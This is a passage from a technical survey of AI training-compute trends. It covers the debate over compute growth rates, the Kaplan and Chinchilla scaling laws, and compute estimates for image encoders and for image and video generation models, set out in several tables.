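The same uncertainty affects an argument about whether compute growth stopped after 2017. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that compared AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold growth per year. OpenAI attributed most of this to researchers learning to use more chips at once. Most large results used one to eight GPUs until 2014 and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016, when larger batches and specialised chips raised the limit again. The company thought growth could continue for several years because the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

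Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they had assumed. Growth that fast would also be harder to sustain. Garfinkel cited Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) for the view that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

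By 2021, the rapid growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported seemed to have ended. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. At OpenAI's rate, the record would have risen almost 600-fold over that period.

Sevilla and colleagues replied in 2022 that both analyses had assumed a single trend where there were two. Most models followed a regular trend, with compute doubling every five to six months both before and after 2016. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the regular trend predicted, and compute in this large-scale group doubled only about every ten months. A fit that starts with ordinary models in 2012 and ends with AlphaGo Zero in 2017 moves from the regular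 group to the large-scale one, which makes growth look very steep. A comparison of AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 stays within the slower, large-scale group. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted all their models from AlexNet to AlphaZero together, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result.

The weak point of the analysis is how Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models. They picked the models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, but the large-scale group never had more than 32 models, and they said they were not confident in the distinction between these models and the rest.

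The next table compares the rates by extending each one from GPT-3 to July 2025, when Grok 4 was released with 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. None of the analyses presented its rate as a five-year forecast.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Implied record in July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.4 months | 8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Lyzhov | more than 2 years | less than 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 9.9 months | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
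| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 5.7 months | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

OpenAI described the past growth in training compute well. The doubling time from AlexNet to GNMT was 3.5 months, so growth before 2017 was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. But Garfinkel and Carey were right that this pace would not last.

Lyzhov was right that the compute record had barely risen, if AlphaGo Zero's total includes self-play. Without self-play, compute doubled about every eight months from GNMT to GPT-3, so growth slowed but did not stop. Either way, the slow period was little help in predicting later growth.

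Sevilla and colleagues came closest, but with the rate they had estimated for regular models. The largest models went on to grow at that rate, so the ten-month doubling time estimated for them was probably a result of the small sample, as Sevilla and colleagues had suspected it might be.

### The first scaling laws

Growth resumed because developers had found something worth spending the money on. One thing that made language attractive was that they could predict what a larger run would achieve. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, L, which is its average error in predicting the next token. It is expressed in nats, a logarithmic unit: at a loss of 1.7 nats, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 18%. They found three formulas, each of which applies when only one resource is scarce:

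L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days

Because the exponents are small, ten times more compute lowers the loss by only 11%, which supports Garfinkel's point about poor returns. But a company could use the formulas to estimate the result of a run before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smooth decline in loss might conceal abrupt changes in what models can do.

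"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so a tenfold budget called for a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI released GPT-3 four months after the paper, and Jared Kaplan worked on both. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers also increased size much more than data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

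Kaplan and colleagues knew that this recipe could not work indefinitely. With so little new data, the second formula limits how low the loss can go, and the third eventually predicts a loss below that limit. They estimated that the two formulas would conflict at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That was far more compute than any language model had used at the time, but Megatron-Turing NLG reached it in less than two years.

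### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the loss with a single formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for too little training. Under the 6ND rule, a fixed budget means that doubling N halves D. The best split is the point at which making the model slightly larger reduces the second term by exactly as much as the lost data increases the third. This gives:

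best N ∝ C^(β ÷ (α + β)) and best D ∝ C^(α ÷ (α + β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, and parameters and tokens should grow together. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways:

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each point in training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
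| Hoffmann and colleagues, different model sizes at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model performs best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured performance partway through, which made short training look worse than it was. The distortion was greatest at small compute budgets, where it favoured small models, so it exaggerated how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

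To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. DeepMind also switched to a better method of updating the parameters, so the changes in model size and data may not explain the whole gain, and the comparison rests on just two large runs.

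In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the third estimate's data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The reported confidence intervals were also too narrow, since intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments. A corrected fit agreed with the other two estimates, which strengthens the case for growing model size and training data equally.

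The Chinchilla rule of training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gave developers better models for the same compute, but it did not reduce demand for compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' first estimate was that a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times the compute OpenAI used. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

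Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 2-7B, for example, used nearly 300. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the 20-token rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Text, transfer and paying users

Training compute rose 118-fold from BERT-Large to T5-11B before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so those laws can't have started the move to language. Developers could already see other advantages in language.

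One reason language models became the largest training runs was that people had already written the training data. Kaplan and colleagues assembled 23 billion tokens by collecting web pages from Reddit links that other users had upvoted. Nobody had to label the pages, since the next word serves as the correct answer. Chinchilla's dataset was about 60 times larger. DeepMind had used nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute to generate games, while language model developers could use nearly all of theirs for learning.

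Skills learned from text also carried over to other tasks, whereas AlphaStar could do nothing outside StarCraft. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web pages like those in the training data. The loss on books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step with the loss on the web pages. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU after seeing only five worked examples per subject, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-3's scores in general call for some caution, because OpenAI discovered after training that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and it could not afford to train the model again.

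Language models also offered the prospect of revenue. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, while DeepMind's game-playing systems brought it publicity. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside estimates of training costs, which were $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Microsoft had given OpenAI a reported $500 million in cloud computing credits, enough for about a hundred runs at GPT-3's estimated cost. Sevilla and colleagues thought the size of those credits might limit growth, but OpenAI later trained GPT-4 with 68 times as much compute as GPT-3.

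Products also help indirectly, because a company with many users has more hardware to draw on. OpenAI noted in 2018 that companies used most of their neural network compute to run models rather than train them, and that they could repurpose those chips for training.

The companies did not publish their budget decisions, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. OpenAI had no revenue from GPT-3 until after training it, but may have trained it in the hope of revenue, and actual sales became a reason to train its successors. Training compute shows the change in priorities more clearly. In December 2021 DeepMind published Student of Games, a game-playing system, and two days later Gopher, a language model that had used 17 times as much compute. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that language and image generation had dominated the largest training runs since 2021.

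### The current rate and the largest known run

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four to six), doubling roughly every five months. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

The following month, *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026), citing the New York Times, gave a larger public estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice Grok 4's total. The hardware makes this estimate plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which have a peak of roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 33% utilisation, 100,000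 of them would perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

If record training compute had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, almost four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Either growth has slowed since mid-2025, or another developer has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

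## Image recognition models from AlexNet to ViT-22B and after

Image recognition models identify what a picture shows. They led the revival of neural networks in 2012. ViT-22B, a Google model from 2023, is the largest that Epoch AI lists under vision alone, but the language model Grok 4 used about 2,600 times as much training compute. The table shows the main steps from AlexNet to ViT-22B.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new |
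|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | A deep network on graphics chips |
| VGG16 | University of Oxford | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | More layers |
| JFT | Google, Carnegie Mellon | July 2017 | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 300 million labelled pictures |
| ResNeXt-101 | Facebook | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | Hashtags as labels |
| Noisy Student | Google, Carnegie Mellon | November 2019 | 2.6 × 10²² | Labels from another model |
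| ViT-G/14 | Google | June 2021 | 5.8 × 10²² | A large transformer |
| ViT-22B | Google | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10²³ | Stable training at 22 billion parameters |

A few other models also set records. A Google network from July 2012 took slightly more compute than AlexNet. In 2016 Google used 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than it used for the JFT model, to train thousands of small networks in search of a good design. Two more Google models, Meta Pseudo Labels (4.8 × 10²² FLOP) and CoCa (7.3 × 10²² FLOP), held the record shortly before ViT-G/14 and ViT-22B.

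Training compute rose about 400,000-fold in the 10.4 years from AlexNet to ViT-22B, or 3.5-fold per year, compared with 4.4-fold per year for notable models as a whole. Most of the growth came early, with compute rising 5.8-fold per year until ResNeXt-101 and 1.9-fold per year from then until ViT-22B.

### Finding enough labelled pictures

AlexNet's developers trained it on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. Graphics chips can carry out many multiplications at once, which makes them well suited to neural networks. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and it beat every earlier method in the annual ImageNet contest. ImageNet accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a model's top guess is right, became the field's standard measure.

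VGG16 had 16 layers, twice as many as AlexNet, and took about 26 times as much compute to train. Better designs then reduced the need for extra compute. Microsoft's 2015 model ResNet-152 had 152 layers and was more accurate than VGG16, but took slightly less compute.

A large network can memorise 1.3 million pictures instead of learning features that carry over to new ones, so further growth required more data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) traces how developers found it. Google built JFT, a private collection of 300 million pictures labelled largely automatically. Facebook trained ResNeXt-101 to predict the hashtags that Instagram users had attached to their photos. Hashtags are often wrong or irrelevant, but Facebook did not have to pay anyone to write them.

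For Noisy Student, Google trained a "teacher" neural network on ImageNet, used it to label a much larger set of pictures, and trained a larger "student" on both sets, distorting the pictures to make the task harder. The student then served as the teacher for the next round.

The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Google introduced in 2020, applied the transformer design behind language models to images. It cuts each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, whereas a transformer has to learn this from data. Siméoni and colleagues point out that it took other researchers considerable effort to match the original ViT without Google's JFT dataset.

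Vision transformers trained on JFT used compute very efficiently. ViT-H/14, the largest of the first models, scored 88.55% on ImageNet with a sixth of the compute used for Noisy Student, which scored 88.3%.

### Diminishing returns on ImageNet

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, looked for a scaling law like those for language. They trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion pictures, and found that the best error rate for a given amount of compute followed this formula:

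E = a × (C + d)^−b + c

E is the error rate, C is training compute, and a, b, c and d are constants fitted to the results. The error fell along a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, as it does for language models. The constant d corrects for very small models, which do better than a power law predicts because even a crude guess is sometimes right. The constant c, which matters more for large models, is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The largest models were already approaching it.

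Zhai and colleagues also found that model size, data and compute had to increase together. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion images helped the largest models but not the small ones. Large models learned more from each image. In tests with only ten labelled examples per category, the smallest model had to see nearly 100 times as many images in training as a mid-sized one to do equally well.

ViT-G/14, the largest model in "Scaling Vision Transformers", set an ImageNet record of 90.45%, only a quarter of a point above Meta Pseudo Labels. The gain was small partly because some ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete. But on ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same pictures, ViT-G/14 still scored only 90.81%, compared with 90.72% for ViT-H/14, despite using thirteen times the compute. The benefit was clearer on harder tests. With ten examples per category, ViT-G/14 reached 84.86%, more than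 five points above ViT-H/14.

Before Google could train a much larger model, it had to stop training from breaking down after a few thousand steps, which happened at around 8 billion parameters. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each patch draws on every other patch, and in these runs almost all the weight fell on a single patch. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the numbers that enter the attention calculation (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023).

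"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" compared ViT-22B with smaller models by freezing each network and training only a simple classifier on its output. ObjectNet, in the last column, contains photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.3 | 86.66 | 90.05 | 63.84 |
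| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 | 88.98 | 90.60 | 69.55 |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 | 89.26 | 90.74 | 71.54 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 | 89.51 | 90.94 | 74.30 |

ViT-22B has 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G/14. It made about 5% fewer errors on ImageNet and 16% fewer on ObjectNet. ObjectNet accuracy was still rising by several points, but a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that the gains from scaling were nearly exhausted.

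The gains also depended on the amount of labelled data. In segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to an object or surface, ViT-22B beat ViT-G by 2.3 points after fine-tuning on 1,200 images, but the two performed about equally well with the full training set.

ViT-22B was also useful for training smaller models. Djolonga and colleagues trained a model about 250 times smaller to imitate it, a method called distillation. The small model scored 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with at most 86.7% for earlier models of that size. A company could therefore pay for one very large training run and then use only the small models distilled from it.

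### Whether any later encoder passed ViT-22B

After ViT-22B, the largest image models were mostly vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for other systems to use. Two early models, both released by Meta in April 2023, used about 25 times less compute than ViT-22B. Epoch AI estimates 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, and 7.8 × 10²¹ for Segment Anything, which outlines objects in pictures.

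Comparing ViT-22B with the larger encoders that followed requires a closer look at its own figure. Google trained it for 177,000 steps on batches of about 65,500 pictures, with 256 patches per picture. At six FLOP per parameter per token:

177,000 × 65,500 × 256 × 6 × 21.7 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is twice Epoch AI's estimate, possibly because of different readings of the word "core". Djolonga and colleagues report that training processed 1,150 tokens per second per core at 54.9% utilisation. These numbers are consistent only if "core" means a whole TPU v4 chip, which contains two cores. Reading it as half a chip would double the apparent speed, halve the estimated training time and give almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

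The next table applies the same count to later encoders. It covers only the part of each model that processes pictures.

| Encoder | Date | Parameters (billions) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | February 2023 | 21.7 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | February 2024 | 17.5 | up to 1.6 × 10²³ |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | February 2025 | 1 | 6 to 7 × 10²² |
| Perception Encoder | April 2025 | 1.9 | about 1.5 × 10²³ |
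| DINOv3 | August 2025 | 6.7 | 1.5 to 1.8 × 10²³ |

None of these encoders clearly used more training compute than ViT-22B. All of them fall below Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 × 10²³ for ViT-22B and below half of the higher estimate, but the margin under the first figure is small enough that errors in the estimates could reverse the order.

Meta's Perception Encoder is the hardest model to rank by training compute. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025, *Perception Encoder*) trained it on 86 billion samples, starting with small images and ending with large ones. The compute estimate assumes the same mix of image sizes as in their smaller experiments, which averages about 150 patches per image. An average of 196 patches would raise the estimate to Epoch AI's figure for ViT-22B, and about 400 would raise it to the higher figure for that model.

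The training compute figure for *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) assumes that every image was processed in full, and excludes any earlier training of the encoder. That earlier training would have had to use about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the total to match the higher estimate for ViT-22B.

DINOv3's training compute can also be checked against its hardware use. The model learns without labels by training a student network, which sees small and large crops of a picture, to match the output of a teacher network that sees only the large crops. The teacher is a running average of the student's past parameters. Counting operations for the student alone gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and adding the teacher's forward passes raises this to 1.8 × 10²³. But Siméoni and colleagues report only 61,440 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform at most 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers. Even the student-only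 count would require 68% utilisation, which is unusually high. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training with lower-precision numbers could explain the gap.

The whole DINOv3 project took Meta about 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as this main run. One reason was that longer training made the model worse at some tasks. Its accuracy at classifying images kept rising, but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with an extra training stage that kept the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

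Better training methods also let small encoders match much larger ones. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is trained to match pictures with captions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with category names, without training on ImageNet's labels. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 85.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on ObjectNet for the largest version. Google's caption-matching version of ViT-22B had scored 85.9% and 87.6% with about 20 times as many parameters.

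Comparing models by parameter count can mislead, though. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares encoders on outdoor scenes and concludes that pretraining mattered and parameter count did not. A version of DINOv3 with 840 million parameters scored 74.7%, while Microsoft's SwinV2-Giant, with 3 billion, scored 66.1%. Meta had distilled the smaller model from the full DINOv3, and Epoch AI estimates that SwinV2-Giant was trained with only 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller model therefore had dozens of times more training compute behind it, so the result is not evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

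### Encoders inside language models

Many encoders now provide the image input for a language model. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each image patch, a small network called a projector converts these into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes them along with the text. Bolya and colleagues found that the most useful numbers for this purpose came from the middle of their encoder rather than its final layer, so they trained it further with a language model attached to make the final layer produce them.

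*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) compared two small language models, one trained with a SigLIP 2 encoder and the other trained on raw image patches. Both had to predict digits in answers about scanned documents. Replacing a plain grey picture with the document raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but only from 66% to 70% without it. Shuffling the patches removed the encoder's advantage on most types of picture. The encoder therefore mainly helped the model use the arrangement of a picture's parts, including to read text.

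Ge and colleagues estimate that this encoder, a 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2, took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google has already trained it, so anyone can build on it without repeating that computation. A larger encoder may not add much. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a 400-million-parameter encoder did about as well as a larger one at every compute budget in its main comparison, which gives developers little reason to train another model the size of ViT-22B.

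No image encoder has clearly used more training compute than ViT-22B in almost four years, and Siméoni and colleagues describe ImageNet accuracy as having reached a plateau. But training compute has kept growing for the encoders that developers use. Estimated from chip-hours at the same utilisation, DINOv3 took about nine times as much compute as DINOv2 had 28 months earlier. The 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 took about six times as much as its 2023 predecessor.

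Some of the scaling also moved into language models. Google built ViT-22B into PaLI-X, a model for images and text that took 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total. More recently, some developers have dropped the separate image encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B takes in image patches directly, so it learns to process images and language in the same training run. Ge and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and other large models without encoders used a document's layout nearly as much as recent models with encoders did.

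But not all the compute in such a run counts as training in vision. In one of Ge and colleagues' small models without an encoder, the error on text about documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats during training. Replacing the document with a grey picture never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting language better. Large models clearly learn more from pictures than this one did, but how much of their compute goes into that learning is unknown. The size of the shift into language models is therefore uncertain, although it is well established that the records for separate image models have ended.

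## Image and video generation models

Image generators produce a picture, usually from a written description. Their training compute rose quickly until 2022, and no publicly documented still-image model has set a new record since. Video generators have used more compute, although the developers of the best-known ones disclose very little. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the main models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Method |
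|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Nvidia | December 2018 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | Adversarial |
| DALL-E | OpenAI | January 2021 | 4.7 × 10²² | Token by token |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | 3.4 × 10²³ | Diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion | Runway and two German universities | April 2022 | 5.0 × 10²² | Diffusion |
| Parti | Google | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ | Token by token |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²² | Diffusion |
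| Movie Gen Video | Meta | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Diffusion, for video |

StyleGAN is a poor starting point for calculating a growth rate. Its training compute figure is one-thirteenth of the figure for the first generative adversarial networks in 2014, which made much smaller images, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. From DALL-E to Parti, the record for training compute rose 11-fold in 17 months. Stable Diffusion 3 came out 20 months after Parti and used a tenth of Parti's compute.

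Z-Image-Turbo, a later still-image model, came closer to Parti's training compute. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its total training budget was about 12,400 H100-days. At 33% utilisation, that is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times Stable Diffusion 3's total but less than Parti's.

### How image generators are trained

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). It trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

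DALL-E and Parti work like language models. A separate network first converts each picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list, and the model learns to predict the codes one at a time, given the caption and the previous codes.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Meta trained Movie Gen with a variant called flow matching, which *Movie Gen* (2024) describes in detail. The training program takes a real example X₁ and random noise X₀, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them (leaving out a tiny correction):

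Xₜ = t × X₁ + (1 − t) × X₀

The network takes the mixture, the value of t and the caption as input and predicts X₁ − X₀, the direction from the noise to the example. To generate a video, Movie Gen starts from pure noise and takes 50 small steps, each in the direction the network predicts. Training requires only one forward and one backward pass per example, at a single noise level, so the 6ND rule also works for diffusion models.

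### Movie Gen and the cost of video

Video takes more compute per example than images because a clip contains many more tokens. Movie Gen compresses a clip eightfold in height, width and time, then groups the result into patches. A clip of 256 frames at 768 × 768 pixels becomes 32 compressed frames of 2,304 tokens each, or 73,728 tokens.

The cost per token also rises with the length of the clip. In the network's attention layers, every token draws on every other token, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples that part of the work. The 6ND rule leaves this out, and the cost is about twice what it would be in a language model, where each token draws only on earlier ones. For Movie Gen, with 48 layers and a width of 6,144, the training cost per token is:

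parameters: 6 × 30 billion = 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP

attention: 12 × 48 × 6,144 × 73,728 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP

A 768-pixel clip takes about 75 times as much compute as a single picture of the same resolution, although it has only 32 times as many tokens.

Meta trained the model in stages, starting with small pictures, and published the number of examples in each. Assuming that every clip had the full 256 frames, the total can be estimated as follows:

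| Stage | Examples | Tokens per example | Parameters (FLOP) | Attention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.9 × 10²³ | negligible |
| Video, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |
| Video, 768 pixels | 74 million | 73,728 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 2.4 billion | | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The parameter column nearly matches Epoch AI's 1.6 × 10²⁴, so that figure probably excludes attention. Including attention gives 3.2 × 10²⁴, about three-quarters of which came from the 3% of examples that were high-resolution clips. This is an upper estimate because Meta also used shorter clips. If all the clips had been in the shortest group, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

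The hardware is consistent with either figure. Meta used up to 6,144 H100 chips, which at 33% utilisation would perform 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The estimates exclude fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter sound model, and the separate network that sharpens the finished video.

Even the upper estimate is a twelfth of the compute behind Llama 3.1-405B, the language model Meta had released ten weeks earlier.

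### Video and world models since Movie Gen

Some developers of later video models have published enough for a rough estimate. Estimates from chip-hours assume 33% utilisation.

| Model | Date | Published information | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 2.0 | March 2025 | 4,160 H200-days | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Seaweed-7B | 2025 | about 600,000 H100-hours | 7 × 10²³ |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 28 billion active parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 6.7 × 10²³, without attention |

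*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) was an attempt to train a commercial-quality model cheaply. The full run cost about $200,000 at rental prices, and only 37% of the chip time went to high-resolution video. The figure for ByteDance's Seaweed-7B comes from the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026).

Sand.ai's MAGI-2 shows why parameter counts are a bad guide to training compute. According to *MAGI-2* (2026), the model has 480 billion parameters, 16 times as many as Movie Gen, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only about 28 billion of them for each token. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 40% of Movie Gen's compute, assuming one pass through its data.

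World models, a related group, predict how a scene will change, often in response to a user's actions, and many produce their predictions as video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes Nvidia's Cosmos models as a base that developers can fine-tune for robots and other machines.

The survey lists about 20 million H100-hours for Cosmos, but this probably covers the whole project, which included several models and the processing of over 20 million hours of raw video. If one model had used all those hours, its training compute would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, easily the largest known total for video. By the 6ND rule, a model with the 14 billion parameters listed in the survey would have needed about 280 trillion tokens to use that much compute, 30 times as many as Movie Gen, though accounting for attention would lower that number.

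*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the larger version of this newer model ran at 6.73 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip in a test on 2,048 Nvidia GB200 chips. That comes to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP per day across all the chips, so two weeks at this speed would match Epoch AI's figure for Movie Gen.

There is no public training compute figure for OpenAI's Sora 2 or for Google's Veo 3.1, Genie 3 and Genie 4. Google released Genie 4 in late October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes it as a model that turns text and pictures into photorealistic worlds that users can explore in real time.

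Epoch AI thinks that the first Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it labels this speculative and gives no individual estimates. It argues that these models made better video than Meta's Movie Gen and that OpenAI and Google had more computing power than Meta needed to train it. It could not rule out that two Chinese models, Kling and Seedance, also took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

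The argument has two weaknesses. Epoch AI describes Movie Gen as slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP, but its table lists a figure six times lower, so a model could have used several times Movie Gen's compute and still have fallen short of 10²⁵. The quality ranking is also disputed. Meta's human evaluators preferred Movie Gen to Sora overall, though the two comparisons may have involved different versions of Sora. Google and OpenAI have plausibly trained models with more compute than Movie Gen, but how much more is unknown.

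### Scaling laws for diffusion and video

Image and video models follow scaling laws much like those for language. The first results favoured large models. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which covered token-by-token models of images, video and other data, found that the best number of parameters grew roughly as C^0.7, where C is training compute. This was close to what Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. Later work on diffusion models has mostly moved towards the Chinchilla result, in which parameters and data grow together.

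In the largest of these studies, *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a team at Luma AI trained six text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using up to about 10²² FLOP. The team compared its result with that of *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments stayed below 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used similarly small compute budgets for video.

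| Study | Output | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Images | 0.57 |
| Chickering and colleagues | Images | 0.50 |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Ge and colleagues | Video | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 0.41 |

The two recent image studies produced closely matching results with very different network designs. The video studies reached different conclusions about whether extra compute should go mainly into parameters or data. Yin and colleagues fitted their law to runs of at most 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on low-resolution clips, so it is the weaker guide to large models, although it predicted the loss of a run with about 100 times more compute to within 0.15%.

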